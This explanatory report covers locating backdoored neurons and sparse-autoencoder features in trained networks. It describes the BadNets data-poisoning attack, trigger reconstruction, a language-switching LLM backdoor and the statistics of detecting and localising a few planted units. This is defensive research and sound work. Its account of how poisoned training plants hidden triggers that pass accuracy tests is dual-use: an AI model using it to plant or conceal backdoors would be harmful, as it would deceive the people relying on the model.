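# Locating backdoored or anomalous neurons and features in trained neural networks

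## What it means to find planted units in a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs match a collection of examples. Modern networks have millions or billions of weights and nobody inspects them one by one, so whoever controls the training can add behaviour that later users did not ask for and will not notice. Researchers in computer security and in interpretability (the study of how trained networks work inside) try to find the parts that carry such behaviour. They usually look at neurons, or at "features", which a second network extracts from the activity of many neurons. This report calls either one a *unit*, because a search scores each neuron or feature separately. A *planted unit* is one that carries the added behaviour, or some other anomaly that somebody introduced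 on purpose.

### Neurons

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive totals as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with weights *w* and bias *b* thus turns an input *x* into a single number, its activation:

*a* = φ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

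Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next.

In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the picture or of the previous layer's output. The network applies the same weights, called a filter, at every position. The resulting grid of activations, called a channel, is in effect a map of where the filter's pattern occurs, and it becomes input to the next layer. All the neurons in a channel share one filter, so researchers generally count the channel as a single unit. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Channel 150 of the 512 in its last convolutional layer responded to airplanes, although the training data had no airplane label.

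Most language models use another design, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, often thousands of numbers long, for each token. Each block of the network adds to this vector, which is called the residual stream. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens. Feed-forward blocks, which contain the neurons, process each token separately.

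Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, describe each feed-forward neuron by two vectors. Its input weights *w*ᵢ, multiplied with the normalised stream, determine how strongly it fires. Its output vector *v*ᵢ is what it adds to the stream, scaled by its activation *a*ᵢ. Over all its neurons the block computes

*x* → *x* + *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …

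*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) likened this to a memory, with the input weights as a key that matches some pattern and the output vector as the stored value. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that many recent models use a gated variant, in which a further set of input weights produces a factor that multiplies the activation. The output side stays the same.

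Since the block only adds to a running total, a researcher can subtract one neuron's contribution exactly. Tracing that neuron's effect is harder, because every later component receives only the total.

### Features

Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. In the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat superposition as a hypothesis, because such neurons can also arise in networks with more neurons than concepts.

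A feature is a direction in the network's activation space. Barez and colleagues define the term more strictly, requiring that a feature predict a concept and also influence the network's behaviour where that concept is involved. Under a looser definition, which is more convenient for a search, any direction the extraction method returns is a feature, and its influence on behaviour has to be tested.

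The standard extraction method is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network under study, which they leave unchanged. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of feature activations *h*, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector as a sum of directions *d*ⱼ:

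*x̂* = *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

Training minimises the squared error between *x* and *x̂* plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *h*ⱼ. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each input from few features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features.

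The researcher chooses the number of features, unlike the number of neurons, which complicates the search for planted units. Zhang and colleagues give a typical range of 16 to 128 times the width of the vector, or roughly 65,000 to 524,000 features for a stream of 4,096 numbers. Some features never fire. Others are near-copies of one another, so a single planted behaviour may appear as several features.

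### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has trained into a network to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the original demonstration. It describes a customer who specifies an architecture, pays an outside firm to train the network, and accepts the result if it does well on images the customer held back.

Gu and colleagues' main example was a detector for American traffic signs, which sorts signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The attack changed only the training data. They copied some of the training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs, relabelled the stop signs among them as speed limits, and trained the network as usual. The network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for a network trained on unaltered data. It labelled 90.3% of the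 stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits. When the trigger was a picture of a flower, accuracy on clean images was 90.2%, slightly higher than with unaltered data. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

An accuracy test misses a backdoor because its ordinary images don't contain the trigger. Adding more ordinary images does not help. To expose the backdoor, the customer would have to guess the trigger, which could be nearly anything.

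The backdoor was easier to see inside the network. Gu and colleagues averaged the activations of the last convolutional layer over clean images and over triggered ones, for a version of the attack that assigned random wrong labels. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present. To test whether these neurons mattered, the team multiplied their input weights by 20 and then retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, so the neurons were probably slightly active on ordinary images too.

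### The search problem

Gu and colleagues knew the trigger and could see the difference in a picture, but the general problem is harder. A network has *n* units, and *k* of them are planted, forming an unknown set called the support. The searcher computes a score for each unit, such as the change in its activation when the trigger appears or the size of its weights, then names every unit whose score passes a threshold, or the few with the highest scores. The scores of ordinary units also vary, and their distribution is called the null distribution. How far a planted unit's score must stand out from the null distribution depends on *n*, *k* and the noise, and in simple cases mathematicians can calculate this distance exactly.

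Searching for planted units assumes that a few units can carry a behaviour, which is true in at least some ordinary networks. Bau and colleagues ablated selected channels by setting their output to zero (some researchers substitute the unit's average activation instead). When they ablated the 20 channels, out of 512, that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, accuracy at judging whether a scene was a ski resort fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all 365 scene categories fell from 53.3% to 52.6%.

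Someone searching a network may want to know whether anything is planted in it (detection), which units carry it (localisation), or how to change the behaviour by changing those units (control). Success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

Scores can reveal that a layer contains planted neurons without showing which ones they are. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, 100 of them planted, and each neuron's score is independent random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, plus 1 if the neuron is planted. The scores then sum to about 100 on average. Without planted neurons, the sum would average zero with a standard deviation of about 32 and reach 100 in fewer than one layer in a thousand, so detection succeeds. Localisation fails badly, because a list of all neurons scoring above 1 would contain about 50 planted neurons and 143 clean ones.

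Now suppose the added amount is 10. A threshold of 5 separates the two groups almost without error, and the searcher has the exact support. Control can still fail if training created a second route from trigger to output through the attention blocks, which nobody scored, because the backdoor then keeps working after all 100 neurons are ablated. Barez and colleagues stress that transformers often hold the same information in several places, so a component with a strong measured effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found SAE features that flagged a trigger almost perfectly, but removing them barely affected the backdoor.

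Control over a behaviour includes both stopping it and causing it. Ablation tests whether the behaviour stops without the unit. Steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activations of an untriggered input, tests whether the unit is enough to cause the behaviour. A defender can also get some control with almost no localisation by corrupting a whole region of the network, though this tends to damage normal abilities too.

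Security researchers divide the task a little differently. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, lists detecting, identifying and mitigating a backdoor as its goals. Identifying a backdoor here means reconstructing its trigger, which a defender can do without locating any neurons.

### What the searcher has to work with

How a defender can search for planted units depends on what they have to work with. Wang and colleagues assume a defender with the network and a set of correctly labelled clean inputs. These inputs show how each unit normally behaves but don't activate the backdoor, so a unit that responds only to the trigger will look inactive. Inactivity is weak evidence of a backdoor, because units for rare, legitimate inputs look inactive too. When Wang and colleagues tried an earlier defence that removes neurons of little use on ordinary inputs, the performance of their traffic-sign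 model dropped rapidly. Their own method uses the clean inputs to compute, for each label, the smallest alteration that makes the network assign that label to images of every other class. A label that needs an abnormally small alteration is suspect, and the alteration itself serves as an approximate trigger.

Researchers who have triggered inputs can compare each unit's activity with and without the trigger, which is how Gu and colleagues found their three groups. The comparison needs good controls, because a unit that fires on triggered text may be responding to the backdoor's result, and it would then also fire when the same result occurred without the trigger. Antoun and colleagues studied a backdoor that makes a model change language, so they included ordinary translation requests among their controls.

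A searcher who has only the weights can measure how large each neuron's weights are and how closely its input weights align with the output vectors of earlier neurons. Knittel and Pfister found that most of these alignments are close to zero, so the exceptions provide a rough wiring diagram before anyone runs the network. The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require a trigger. But the searcher can't tell from the weights how often or how strongly a unit fires in use, and clean networks also contain unusually large weights.

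A reference model is a trusted earlier copy of the same network. Subtracting it from the current network removes whatever the two share and leaves everything the later training changed, including innocent changes. Barez and colleagues warn that later training can rotate the feature direction that represents an old concept, and that current methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

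### Measuring success

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, 10 of them planted, and a searcher names 12 and then ablates them.

| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| Planted units on the searcher's list | 8 |
| Planted units missing from the list | 2 |
| Ordinary units on the list | 4 |
| Ordinary units not on the list | 986 |
| Triggered inputs in the test | 200 |
| Triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output before ablation | 188 |
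| Triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output after ablation | 30 |

*Precision* is the share of listed units that are planted, 8 of 12, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of planted units that are on the list, 8 of 10, or 80%. *F1* is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 73%, and it is high only when both are high. The *false-positive rate* is the share of ordinary units that are on the list, 4 of 990, or 0.4%. This rate is low even though a third of the list is wrong, and at the same rate a search through 500,000 SAE features would wrongly list about 2,000.

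The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. It falls from 94% to 15% in the example. It means little without the accuracy on clean inputs, since a network that outputs nonsense has an attack success rate of zero.

The literature reports precision and recall over both inputs and units. When Antoun and colleagues report that a feature has 95% recall and 19% precision, they are scoring that one feature as a detector of triggered prompts. It fires on nearly all of them, but most of its firings are on other inputs, so its F1 is 32%. Scoring a list of units requires the true support (the list of units that were actually planted), which an experimenter has only after inserting the units by hand or simulating them. When a backdoor comes out of ordinary training on poisoned data, no such list exists. Researchers then have to rely instead on how well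 each unit separates triggered inputs from clean ones and on how the attack changes when they alter the units they found.

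## Seven shifted units among 12,000: how strong the signal must be

An experimenter who simulates the scores knows the true support, and for the simplest simulation mathematicians have worked out how strong the signal has to be. Each of *n* units gets a score *x*. An ordinary unit's score is pure noise *z*. A planted unit's score is the same kind of noise plus a fixed amount *a*, the shift:

ordinary unit: *x* = *z*

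planted unit: *x* = *a* + *z*

The noise values are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a planted unit is shifted by *a* standard deviations. As before, *k* of the *n* units are planted. Statisticians call this the sparse normal means model. It ignores that real activations are correlated and often have heavier tails than the normal distribution, but almost everything in it can be calculated.

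The running example is a layer of 12,000 neurons, roughly the width of a feed-forward block in a mid-sized language model, with seven planted.

### How high noise alone reaches

Write *Q*(*t*) for the chance that one noise value exceeds *t*. Among *n* ordinary units, *nQ*(*t*) will exceed *t* on average. For large *t*,

*Q*(*t*) ≈ e^(−*t*²/2) / (*t*√(2π))

The exponential factor dominates, and setting it equal to 1/*n* gives *t* = √(2 ln *n*). The expected number of noise values above this threshold is 1/(*t*√(2π)), which is below 1 but rises quickly as *t* decreases. So the largest of *n* noise values is close to √(2 ln *n*), in the sense that their ratio tends to 1 as *n* grows.

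For 12,000 units the formula puts the largest noise value at 4.33, which is too high. The median of the largest value is 3.86, and the expected number of noise values above 4.33 is only 0.09. *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (Gao and Stoev, 2018) gives the standard correction, which subtracts (ln ln *n* + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln *n*)). For 12,000 units this is 0.55, which lowers the estimate to 3.78. The correction shrinks so slowly as *n* grows that it matters for networks of any practical size.

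The required signal strength depends only weakly on the number of units. For a sparse autoencoder with 500,000 features, √(2 ln *n*) is 5.12, so searching forty times as many units raises the threshold by less than one standard deviation.

### From the largest noise value to an exact list

Suppose the searcher names every unit that scores above a threshold *t*. To keep ordinary units off the list, *t* has to exceed the largest of *n* − *k* noise values, which sits near √(2 ln(*n* − *k*)). To get every planted unit onto the list, the lowest planted score has to exceed *t*. The planted scores are *a* plus *k* noise values, and by symmetry the lowest of those noise values sits near −√(2 ln *k*). Both conditions can hold only if

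*a* > √(2 ln(*n* − *k*)) + √(2 ln *k*)

Butucea, Ndaoud and colleagues (2018), in *Variable selection with Hamming loss*, proved that this is the dividing line when *n* and *k* both grow and fewer than half the units are planted. If the shift is above the line, a simple threshold drives the expected number of errors to zero. If it stays below the line by a fixed proportion, the expected number of errors grows without limit under any method. In the running example, the shift must exceed 4.33 + 1.97, or about 6.3 standard deviations.

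They also found the best threshold for any particular *n*, *k* and *a*:

*t* = *a*/2 + ln(*n*/*k* − 1)/*a*

This is the score at which a unit is as likely to be planted as not. If half the units were planted, the threshold would be *a*/2, midway between the two groups. It rises as planted units become rarer, because it then takes more evidence to conclude that a unit is planted. Butucea and colleagues showed that no other rule that judges each unit by its own score makes fewer errors in the worst case. A searcher rarely knows *a* and *k*, but this matters little for exact localisation, because the fixed threshold √(2 ln *n*) also succeeds, in the limit, for every shift above the dividing line.

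### Three goals, three boundaries

Detection and almost full localisation ask for less. To compare them with exact localisation, statisticians put rarity and strength on a common scale:

*k* = *n*^(1−β),  *a* = √(2*r* ln *n*)

When β is 1/2, √*n* units are planted, and when β is close to 1, only a few are. When *r* is 1, the average value of a planted unit matches the largest noise value.

For almost full localisation, the threshold should be a little below *a*, so that most planted units pass. Roughly *n*^(1−*r*) ordinary units also pass. They are a negligible share of the list only if *n*^(1−*r*) is much smaller than *n*^(1−β), the number of planted units, which means *r* > β. On the original scale, the shift must exceed about √(2 ln(*n*/*k*)).

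To detect planted units, the searcher only has to notice that too many units score high. Suppose the threshold is √(2*q* ln *n*), with *q* above *r*. The number of ordinary units above it averages about *n*^(1−*q*) and fluctuates by about the square root of that, *n*^((1−*q*)/2). About *n*^(1−β−(√*q*−√*r*)²) planted units also exceed it. Detection works if some choice of *q* makes the planted units outnumber the fluctuation. The best choice is √*q* = 2√*r*, a threshold at twice the shift, which gives the condition *r* > β − 1/2.

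When *r* is more than 1/4, twice the shift lies above nearly all the noise, so there is no point in setting the threshold that high. The best threshold is then √(2 ln *n*), and the condition becomes *r* > (1 − √(1−β))². The two conditions give the same bound at β = 3/4.

| Goal | Condition | Shift needed for *n* = 12,000, *k* = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, β between 1/2 and 3/4 | *r* > β − 1/2 | (does not apply) |
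| Detection, β above 3/4 | *r* > (1 − √(1−β))² | 2.4 |
| Almost full localisation | *r* > β | 3.9 |
| Exact localisation | *r* > (1 + √(1−β))² | 6.3 |

Seven is 12,000 to the power 0.207, so β is 0.793 in the example.

According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), Yuri Ingster obtained the detection boundary first and Jiashun Jin found it independently. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) shows all three boundaries in one diagram. In the region between the detection boundary and *r* = β, the searcher can be nearly certain that something is planted, but any list of suspects contains about as many errors as there are planted units.

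That region narrows as planted units become rarer, and all three conditions approach *r* = 1 as β approaches 1. A single planted unit can be detected only if its score rises above the noise, and then the searcher also knows which unit it is. When β is below 1/2, there are enough planted units to move the sum of all the scores, so a shift much smaller than √(ln *n*) suffices for detection. The layer with 100 planted neurons among 1,000 was such a case.

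### Higher criticism

The argument for the detection boundary assumed that the searcher knew where to put the threshold, which depends on the unknown shift. Higher criticism avoids this assumption by trying every threshold.

The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young researcher pleased to find 11 results significant at the 5% level among 250 tests. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed scoring the whole collection by subtracting the expected share of significant results from the observed share and dividing by the standard deviation. The young researcher's score is −0.43, and a score of 2 or more would suggest a real effect.

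Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, replaced the single 5% level with all levels up to some limit, usually one half. The procedure has three steps:

1. Convert each score to a *p*-value, the chance that an ordinary unit would score at least as high.
2. Sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest, *p*₍₁₎, *p*₍₂₎ and so on.
3. For each *i* up to *n*/2, compute √*n* (*i*/*n* − *p*₍ᵢ₎) / √(*p*₍ᵢ₎(1 − *p*₍ᵢ₎)), and keep the largest result.

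A large higher criticism statistic means that, at some threshold, many more scores are high than noise would produce. Donoho and Jin proved that the test succeeds, in the limit, everywhere above the detection boundary. A likelihood-ratio test can do this too, but only if the searcher specifies *k* and *a* correctly beforehand, which higher criticism doesn't require.

One of their simulations shows why the threshold should be so high. Each run has a million scores, and in half of the runs 1,000 of them come from planted units and are shifted by 2.04. Noise alone puts about 20,700 scores above 2.04, with a standard deviation of 142, and the planted units add about 480, an excess of 3.4 standard deviations. Above 4.08, noise puts only 22.5 scores on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7, and the planted units add about 21. That excess is 4.4 standard deviations, even though 98% of the planted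 units fall below the threshold. Higher criticism separated runs with planted units from runs without them well, but nobody could have located the planted units, because about half of the scores above 4.08 are noise.

A simpler test raises an alarm if the highest score is too high for noise. Its boundary is *r* = (1 − √(1−β))² for every β, so it is weaker than higher criticism when β is below 3/4 and equally good above. With seven shifted units in 12,000, β is above 3/4, so the maximum is just as good. The cutoffs illustrate this. A later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), used simulation to find the value that higher criticism exceeds in 5% of pure-noise samples, which was 4.73 for 5,000 scores and 4.74 for 25,000. At that level, higher criticism on 12,000 neurons raises an alarm if the highest score exceeds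 4.50, the second highest 4.21, the third highest 4.04, or the fifth highest 3.82, and so on down the list. The maximum test has a single cutoff, at 4.45.

Both tests depend on *p*-values from far out in the tail, and the accuracy of these depends on the null distribution. In the review's leukaemia dataset of 3,571 genes, the chance of a score as high as the one observed was about 0.00005 under the assumption of independent normal noise. When Donoho and Jin estimated that chance by randomly shuffling the measurements, they got about 0.01, which is 200 times as large.

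### Checking the three numbers

The values 2.4, 3.9 and 6.3 are limits as *n* goes to infinity, and 12,000 is too small for them to be accurate because the corrections shrink only like ln ln *n* / √(ln *n*). Donoho and Jin give an example with β = 1/2 and *r* = 0.05, where detection is possible in theory. Even with ten billion scores, the excess at the best threshold averages only 2.29 standard deviations, below the asymptotic critical value of 2.50.

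For localisation, the normal tail gives the answer directly. The table uses the best threshold from Butucea and colleagues for each shift.

| Shift | Best threshold | Planted neurons found, of 7 (average) | Ordinary neurons listed (average) | Chance that the list is exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 4.30 | 0.2 | 0.1 | practically 0 |
| 3.9 | 3.86 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0.5% |
| 5.0 | 3.99 | 5.9 | 0.4 | 20% |
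| 6.3 | 4.33 | 6.8 | 0.09 | 77% |
| 7.3 | 4.67 | 6.97 | 0.02 | 95% |

So 6.3 is a fair guide to where exact localisation becomes likely, but a searcher who wants 95% reliability needs about 7.3.

The figure of 3.9 is much less useful, because "almost full" recovery means that errors become a vanishing share of *k*, and with seven planted units a single error is already 14%. At a shift of 3.9, the best threshold nearly equals the shift, so about half of the planted units fall below it. Finding six of the seven on average takes a shift of about 5.

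A shift of 2.4 is too small for reliable detection. At that shift, the maximum test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the seven neurons only 18% of the time. Its detection rate reaches 50% at a shift of 3.1 and 95% at about 4.0. A better test would not make 2.4 sufficient. If each neuron is planted independently with probability 7/12,000, a standard bound based on the Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) implies that any test's false-alarm and miss rates at this shift add up to at least 0.6.

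In practice, the gap between detecting a shift and locating the shifted neurons is smaller than the boundaries suggest. At a shift of 4.0, where detection becomes reliable, the searcher can already identify about four of the seven neurons.

A searcher who can check suspects one by one may prefer a longer list that includes every planted unit. *Sparse Confidence Sets for Normal Mean Models* (Ning and Cheng, 2020) derives the shift this requires. For a fixed false-positive rate, it is the score that ordinary units exceed at that rate, plus √(2 ln *k*), where *k* is the number of planted units. It does not depend on the number of ordinary units. A rate of 1% requires a shift of 2.33 + 1.97 = 4.3 standard deviations. Direct calculation gives an 84% chance that the list contains all seven planted neurons. The list has about 127 units, which is manageable if the next step is to ablate them one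 at a time and test the backdoor after each.

The searcher may also want to know how large each shift is, for instance to judge which neurons contribute most. Ndaoud (2018), in *Interplay of minimax estimation and minimax support recovery under sparsity*, asked when one can estimate the shifts as accurately as if one already knew which neurons had shifted, and found that this does not require locating them exactly. Estimation is easier than exact localisation when *k* is much larger than ln *n*, and harder when *k* is much smaller. With *k* = 7 and ln *n* = 9.4, the two are nearly equally hard, with a required shift of 6.35 for estimation and 6.31 for localisation.

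### What the standard thresholds guarantee

Statisticians who test many hypotheses at once usually choose thresholds based on the kind of false alarm they want to limit. Three procedures are common, and all start from sorted *p*-values and a level α such as 5%.

Bonferroni's procedure lists every unit with a *p*-value below α/*n*. The chance of listing one or more ordinary units is then at most α, even when the scores are correlated. For 12,000 neurons and α = 5%, the cutoff is a score of 4.46.

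Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never lists fewer units. It compares the smallest *p*-value with α/*n*, the next with α/(*n* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. The gain is negligible when planted units are rare, because by the seventh unit the cutoff has dropped by only about 0.0001 standard deviations.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of listed units that are ordinary. It finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th smallest *p*-value is below α*i*/*n*, and lists the *i* units with the smallest *p*-values. If seven units make the list, the seventh needs a score of only 4.02.

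| Procedure | What α limits | Planted neurons found at a shift of 5, of 7 | Ordinary neurons listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Chance of any ordinary unit on the list | 4.9 | 0.05 |
| Holm | Chance of any ordinary unit on the list | 4.9 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of ordinary units on the list | about 5.8 | about 0.3 |

The false-discovery rate is the average share of false alarms over many searches, so the share in any one list may be much higher. In a clean network every listed unit is a false alarm, so the rate equals the chance of listing any unit. Benjamini–Hochberg then limits that chance as strictly as Bonferroni does.

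None of the three guarantees limits how many planted units the searcher misses. This is a problem for a defender, because a missed neuron may keep the backdoor working, while ablating one innocent neuron in 12,000 usually does little harm. Abraham, Castillo and Roquain (2021), in *Sharp multiple testing boundary for sparse sequences*, studied how small any procedure can make the sum of the false-discovery rate and the expected share of planted units missed. The smallest achievable sum falls from 1 to 0 around a shift of √(2 ln(*n*/*k*)), the boundary for almost full localisation. Benjamini–Hochberg achieves this minimum if α decreases slowly with *n*, and near the boundary nearly all of the remaining error consists of misses. The running example shows the same imbalance at a shift of 3.9, with 3.4 planted neurons missed and 0.7 ordinary ones listed.

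Bonferroni and Holm suit the stricter goal of exact localisation. Gao and Stoev proved that both achieve it in the limit whenever the shift is above the boundary for exact localisation, provided that α tends slowly to zero.

### What more inputs buy

So far each unit has had one score. A searcher who runs the network on many inputs can average the scores, as long as every input yields a separate reading for each unit. Averaging *m* independent readings leaves the shift unchanged and divides the standard deviation of the noise by √*m*. A shift of δ per input therefore becomes δ√*m* standard deviations, and reaching a required shift *a* takes

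*m* = (*a*/δ)²

inputs. Suppose a triggered input raises a planted neuron's activation by half a standard deviation, far too little to notice on a single input. In the running example, the detection boundary corresponds to 22 triggered inputs, almost full localisation to 60, and exact localisation to about 160. For a 95% chance of an exact list the number is about 210. Gao and Stoev make the same comparison at β = 3/4, where almost full localisation takes 3 times as many observations as detection, and exact localisation 9 times as many.

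These modest numbers assume that every input contains the trigger. If only 1% do, and the searcher can't tell which, the average shift falls from 0.5 to 0.005. The required number of inputs grows with the square of the dilution, so it rises by a factor of 10,000, to about 1.6 million. About 16,000 of those contain the trigger, a hundred times as many as the searcher would need if they could pick them out. Even a rough way of separating triggered inputs from clean ones therefore greatly reduces the amount of data needed.

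### When the upper tail beats the average

The average is a poor summary if the trigger is rare but has a large effect on each triggered input. For example, 100 of 10,000 inputs might contain a trigger that raises a planted neuron's activation by 4 standard deviations. The searcher has to reduce each neuron's 10,000 activations to one score, which can be done in several ways.

The mean reading of a planted neuron rises by 0.04, which is 4 standard deviations of the mean. By the calculation above, a shift of this size is enough to detect about four of the seven neurons.

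Using each neuron's maximum reading works better. There are 120 million readings, so the threshold has to be 6.14 to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%. A planted neuron has 100 chances to exceed it, each with a probability of 1.6%, and does so at least once 80% of the time, so this method finds between five and six of the seven on average.

An upper quantile, such as the reading that only 50 of the 10,000 inputs exceed, works best. This quantile is about 2.58 for an ordinary neuron, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and about 4.0 for a planted one, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The two groups don't overlap, so ranking neurons by this quantile almost always identifies exactly the planted ones. The quantile is more reliable than the maximum because it draws on dozens of triggered inputs rather than a single reading. It also ignores the thousands of inputs that carry no information.

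Even with the best possible cutoff, counting the readings above it beats using the mean only when a triggered input shifts the activation by a little over one standard deviation or more. With a shift of 0.5, the count needs about 40% more inputs than the mean, so using the upper tail doesn't reduce the 1.6 million inputs needed. A quantile also has to suit the trigger's frequency. If only 10 of the 10,000 inputs had been triggered, the 99.5th percentile, which 50 inputs exceed, would hardly have moved.

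Seven neurons, each shifted by 6.3, raise the sum of all 12,000 scores by 44, but that sum has a standard deviation of 110, so a searcher watching the layer's average activation would notice nothing. Checking the highest score instead would reveal the planted neurons almost every time.

All of these summaries need at least some triggered inputs. A planted ReLU neuron may output exactly zero on every clean input. Its shift on clean data is then zero, and remains zero when multiplied by √*m*, however many clean inputs the defender collects. Any quantile or maximum over clean inputs is also zero.

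## The same search when activations are correlated or heavy-tailed

The requirement of 6.3 standard deviations for an exact list is based on the assumption that every neuron's noise is independent and normal. In a real layer, all the neurons read the same input vector, so an unusual prompt can move thousands of scores at once. Activations can also take extreme values far more often than they would under a normal distribution. Correlated noise can make planted neurons easier to locate if the searcher knows the correlations, while heavy tails make them harder to locate.

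### Thresholds under dependence

Gao and Stoev's guarantee for Bonferroni's procedure above the exact-localisation boundary holds under any dependence between units. The expected number of false alarms is the sum of each ordinary unit's chance of exceeding the threshold. Correlation doesn't change those chances, only whether the false alarms occur singly or together. The same argument applies to planted units that fall below the threshold.

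Their second result is that, for shifts below the boundary, the chance of an exact list tends to zero for any rule that lists every unit above a common threshold, even if the searcher picks the threshold after seeing the scores. For normal noise, this requires that, for any positive level of correlation, the number of units whose correlation with a given unit exceeds that level stays below a fixed limit as the network grows. Negative correlations don't count, and positive ones may fade arbitrarily slowly from one unit to the next. When they fade slowly, though, the asymptotic result can be a poor guide. In simulations with 10,000 units, Gao and Stoev found that a searcher who knows *k* and lists the *k* highest scores can locate weaker signals as the dependence gets stronger.

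The condition excludes layers where large groups of neurons move together. Gao and Stoev give an example with as many blocks as planted units, where all units in a block share one noise value. With 12,000 neurons, seven of them planted, there are seven blocks of about 1,700 and so only seven different noise values, the largest of which is near √(2 ln 7) = 1.97. A threshold at that level has at least a 70% chance of picking out exactly the planted neurons, even if they are shifted by only 3.9.

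The result also applies only to methods that compare raw scores with a threshold. Suppose the neurons come in pairs with a correlation of 0.75, and different pairs are independent. This satisfies the condition, since each neuron is correlated with only one other. But a searcher who knows the pairs can subtract 0.75 times the partner's score from each neuron's score. This reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.66, and a planted neuron keeps its full shift unless its partner is planted too. The shift needed for exact localisation drops from 6.3 to 4.2.

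### One common factor

Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, illustrate correlation across a whole set of scores with a single random value *W* that every unit shares:

ordinary unit: *x* = √ρ *W* + √(1−ρ) *z*

planted unit: *x* = *a* + √ρ *W* + √(1−ρ) *z*

Both *W* and the individual noise *z* are standard normal, so each ordinary score still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any two scores have correlation ρ. With ρ = 0.75, an ordinary score is 0.87*W* + 0.5*z*.

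Suppose the searcher lists every neuron above 3.86, the best threshold for a shift of 3.9 when the noise is independent. The expected number of false alarms is 0.7 with or without the common factor. With independent noise, about half of all searches produce at least one false alarm. With the common factor only 1.5% do, but the lists in those searches contain about 45 ordinary neurons on average. The factor also affects how many planted neurons the searcher finds, shown here for a shift of 5:

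| Common factor *W* | Ordinary neurons listed (average) | Planted neurons found, of 7 (average) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.9 |
| +2 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| +3 | 70 | 7.0 |

Higher criticism would raise a false alarm in nearly half of all clean layers. A factor of only +0.1 raises every score in a clean layer by 0.09, which brings the statistic to about 7.6, above its 5% cutoff of about 4.7.

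The remedy is to subtract the factor. Nearly all the neurons are ordinary, so the median of the 12,000 scores estimates 0.87*W* with a standard error of about 0.006. Subtracting it leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the original. The shift needed falls from 6.3 to about 3.2 for exact localisation, and from 7.3 to about 3.7 for a 95% chance of an exact list.

Subtracting the median from every score is the same as adding the median to the threshold, so this is a thresholding rule that succeeds well below the independent-noise boundary. It doesn't contradict Gao and Stoev's second result, because every neuron here is strongly correlated with all 11,999 others.

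### Predicting each neuron from the others

Real neurons respond to shared influences by different amounts and in different directions, so subtracting the same number from every score isn't enough. The general method is to predict each neuron's score from the scores of the others and subtract the prediction. Planted neurons are rare, so the prediction captures mostly shared noise and leaves the planted neurons' shift nearly intact.

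Hall and Jin (2009) built a detection test on this idea in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*. They argued that independent noise is the hardest case for detection because correlated noise contains less uncertainty. At the extreme, perfectly correlated noise is a constant that can be subtracted.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise and Ω its inverse. In Jin and Ke's version, innovated higher criticism has three steps:

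1. Multiply the list of scores by Ω, and scale each result so that its noise has standard deviation 1.
2. Convert the results to *p*-values.
3. Compute the higher criticism statistic as usual, but with a higher cutoff, because the transformed noise is still correlated.

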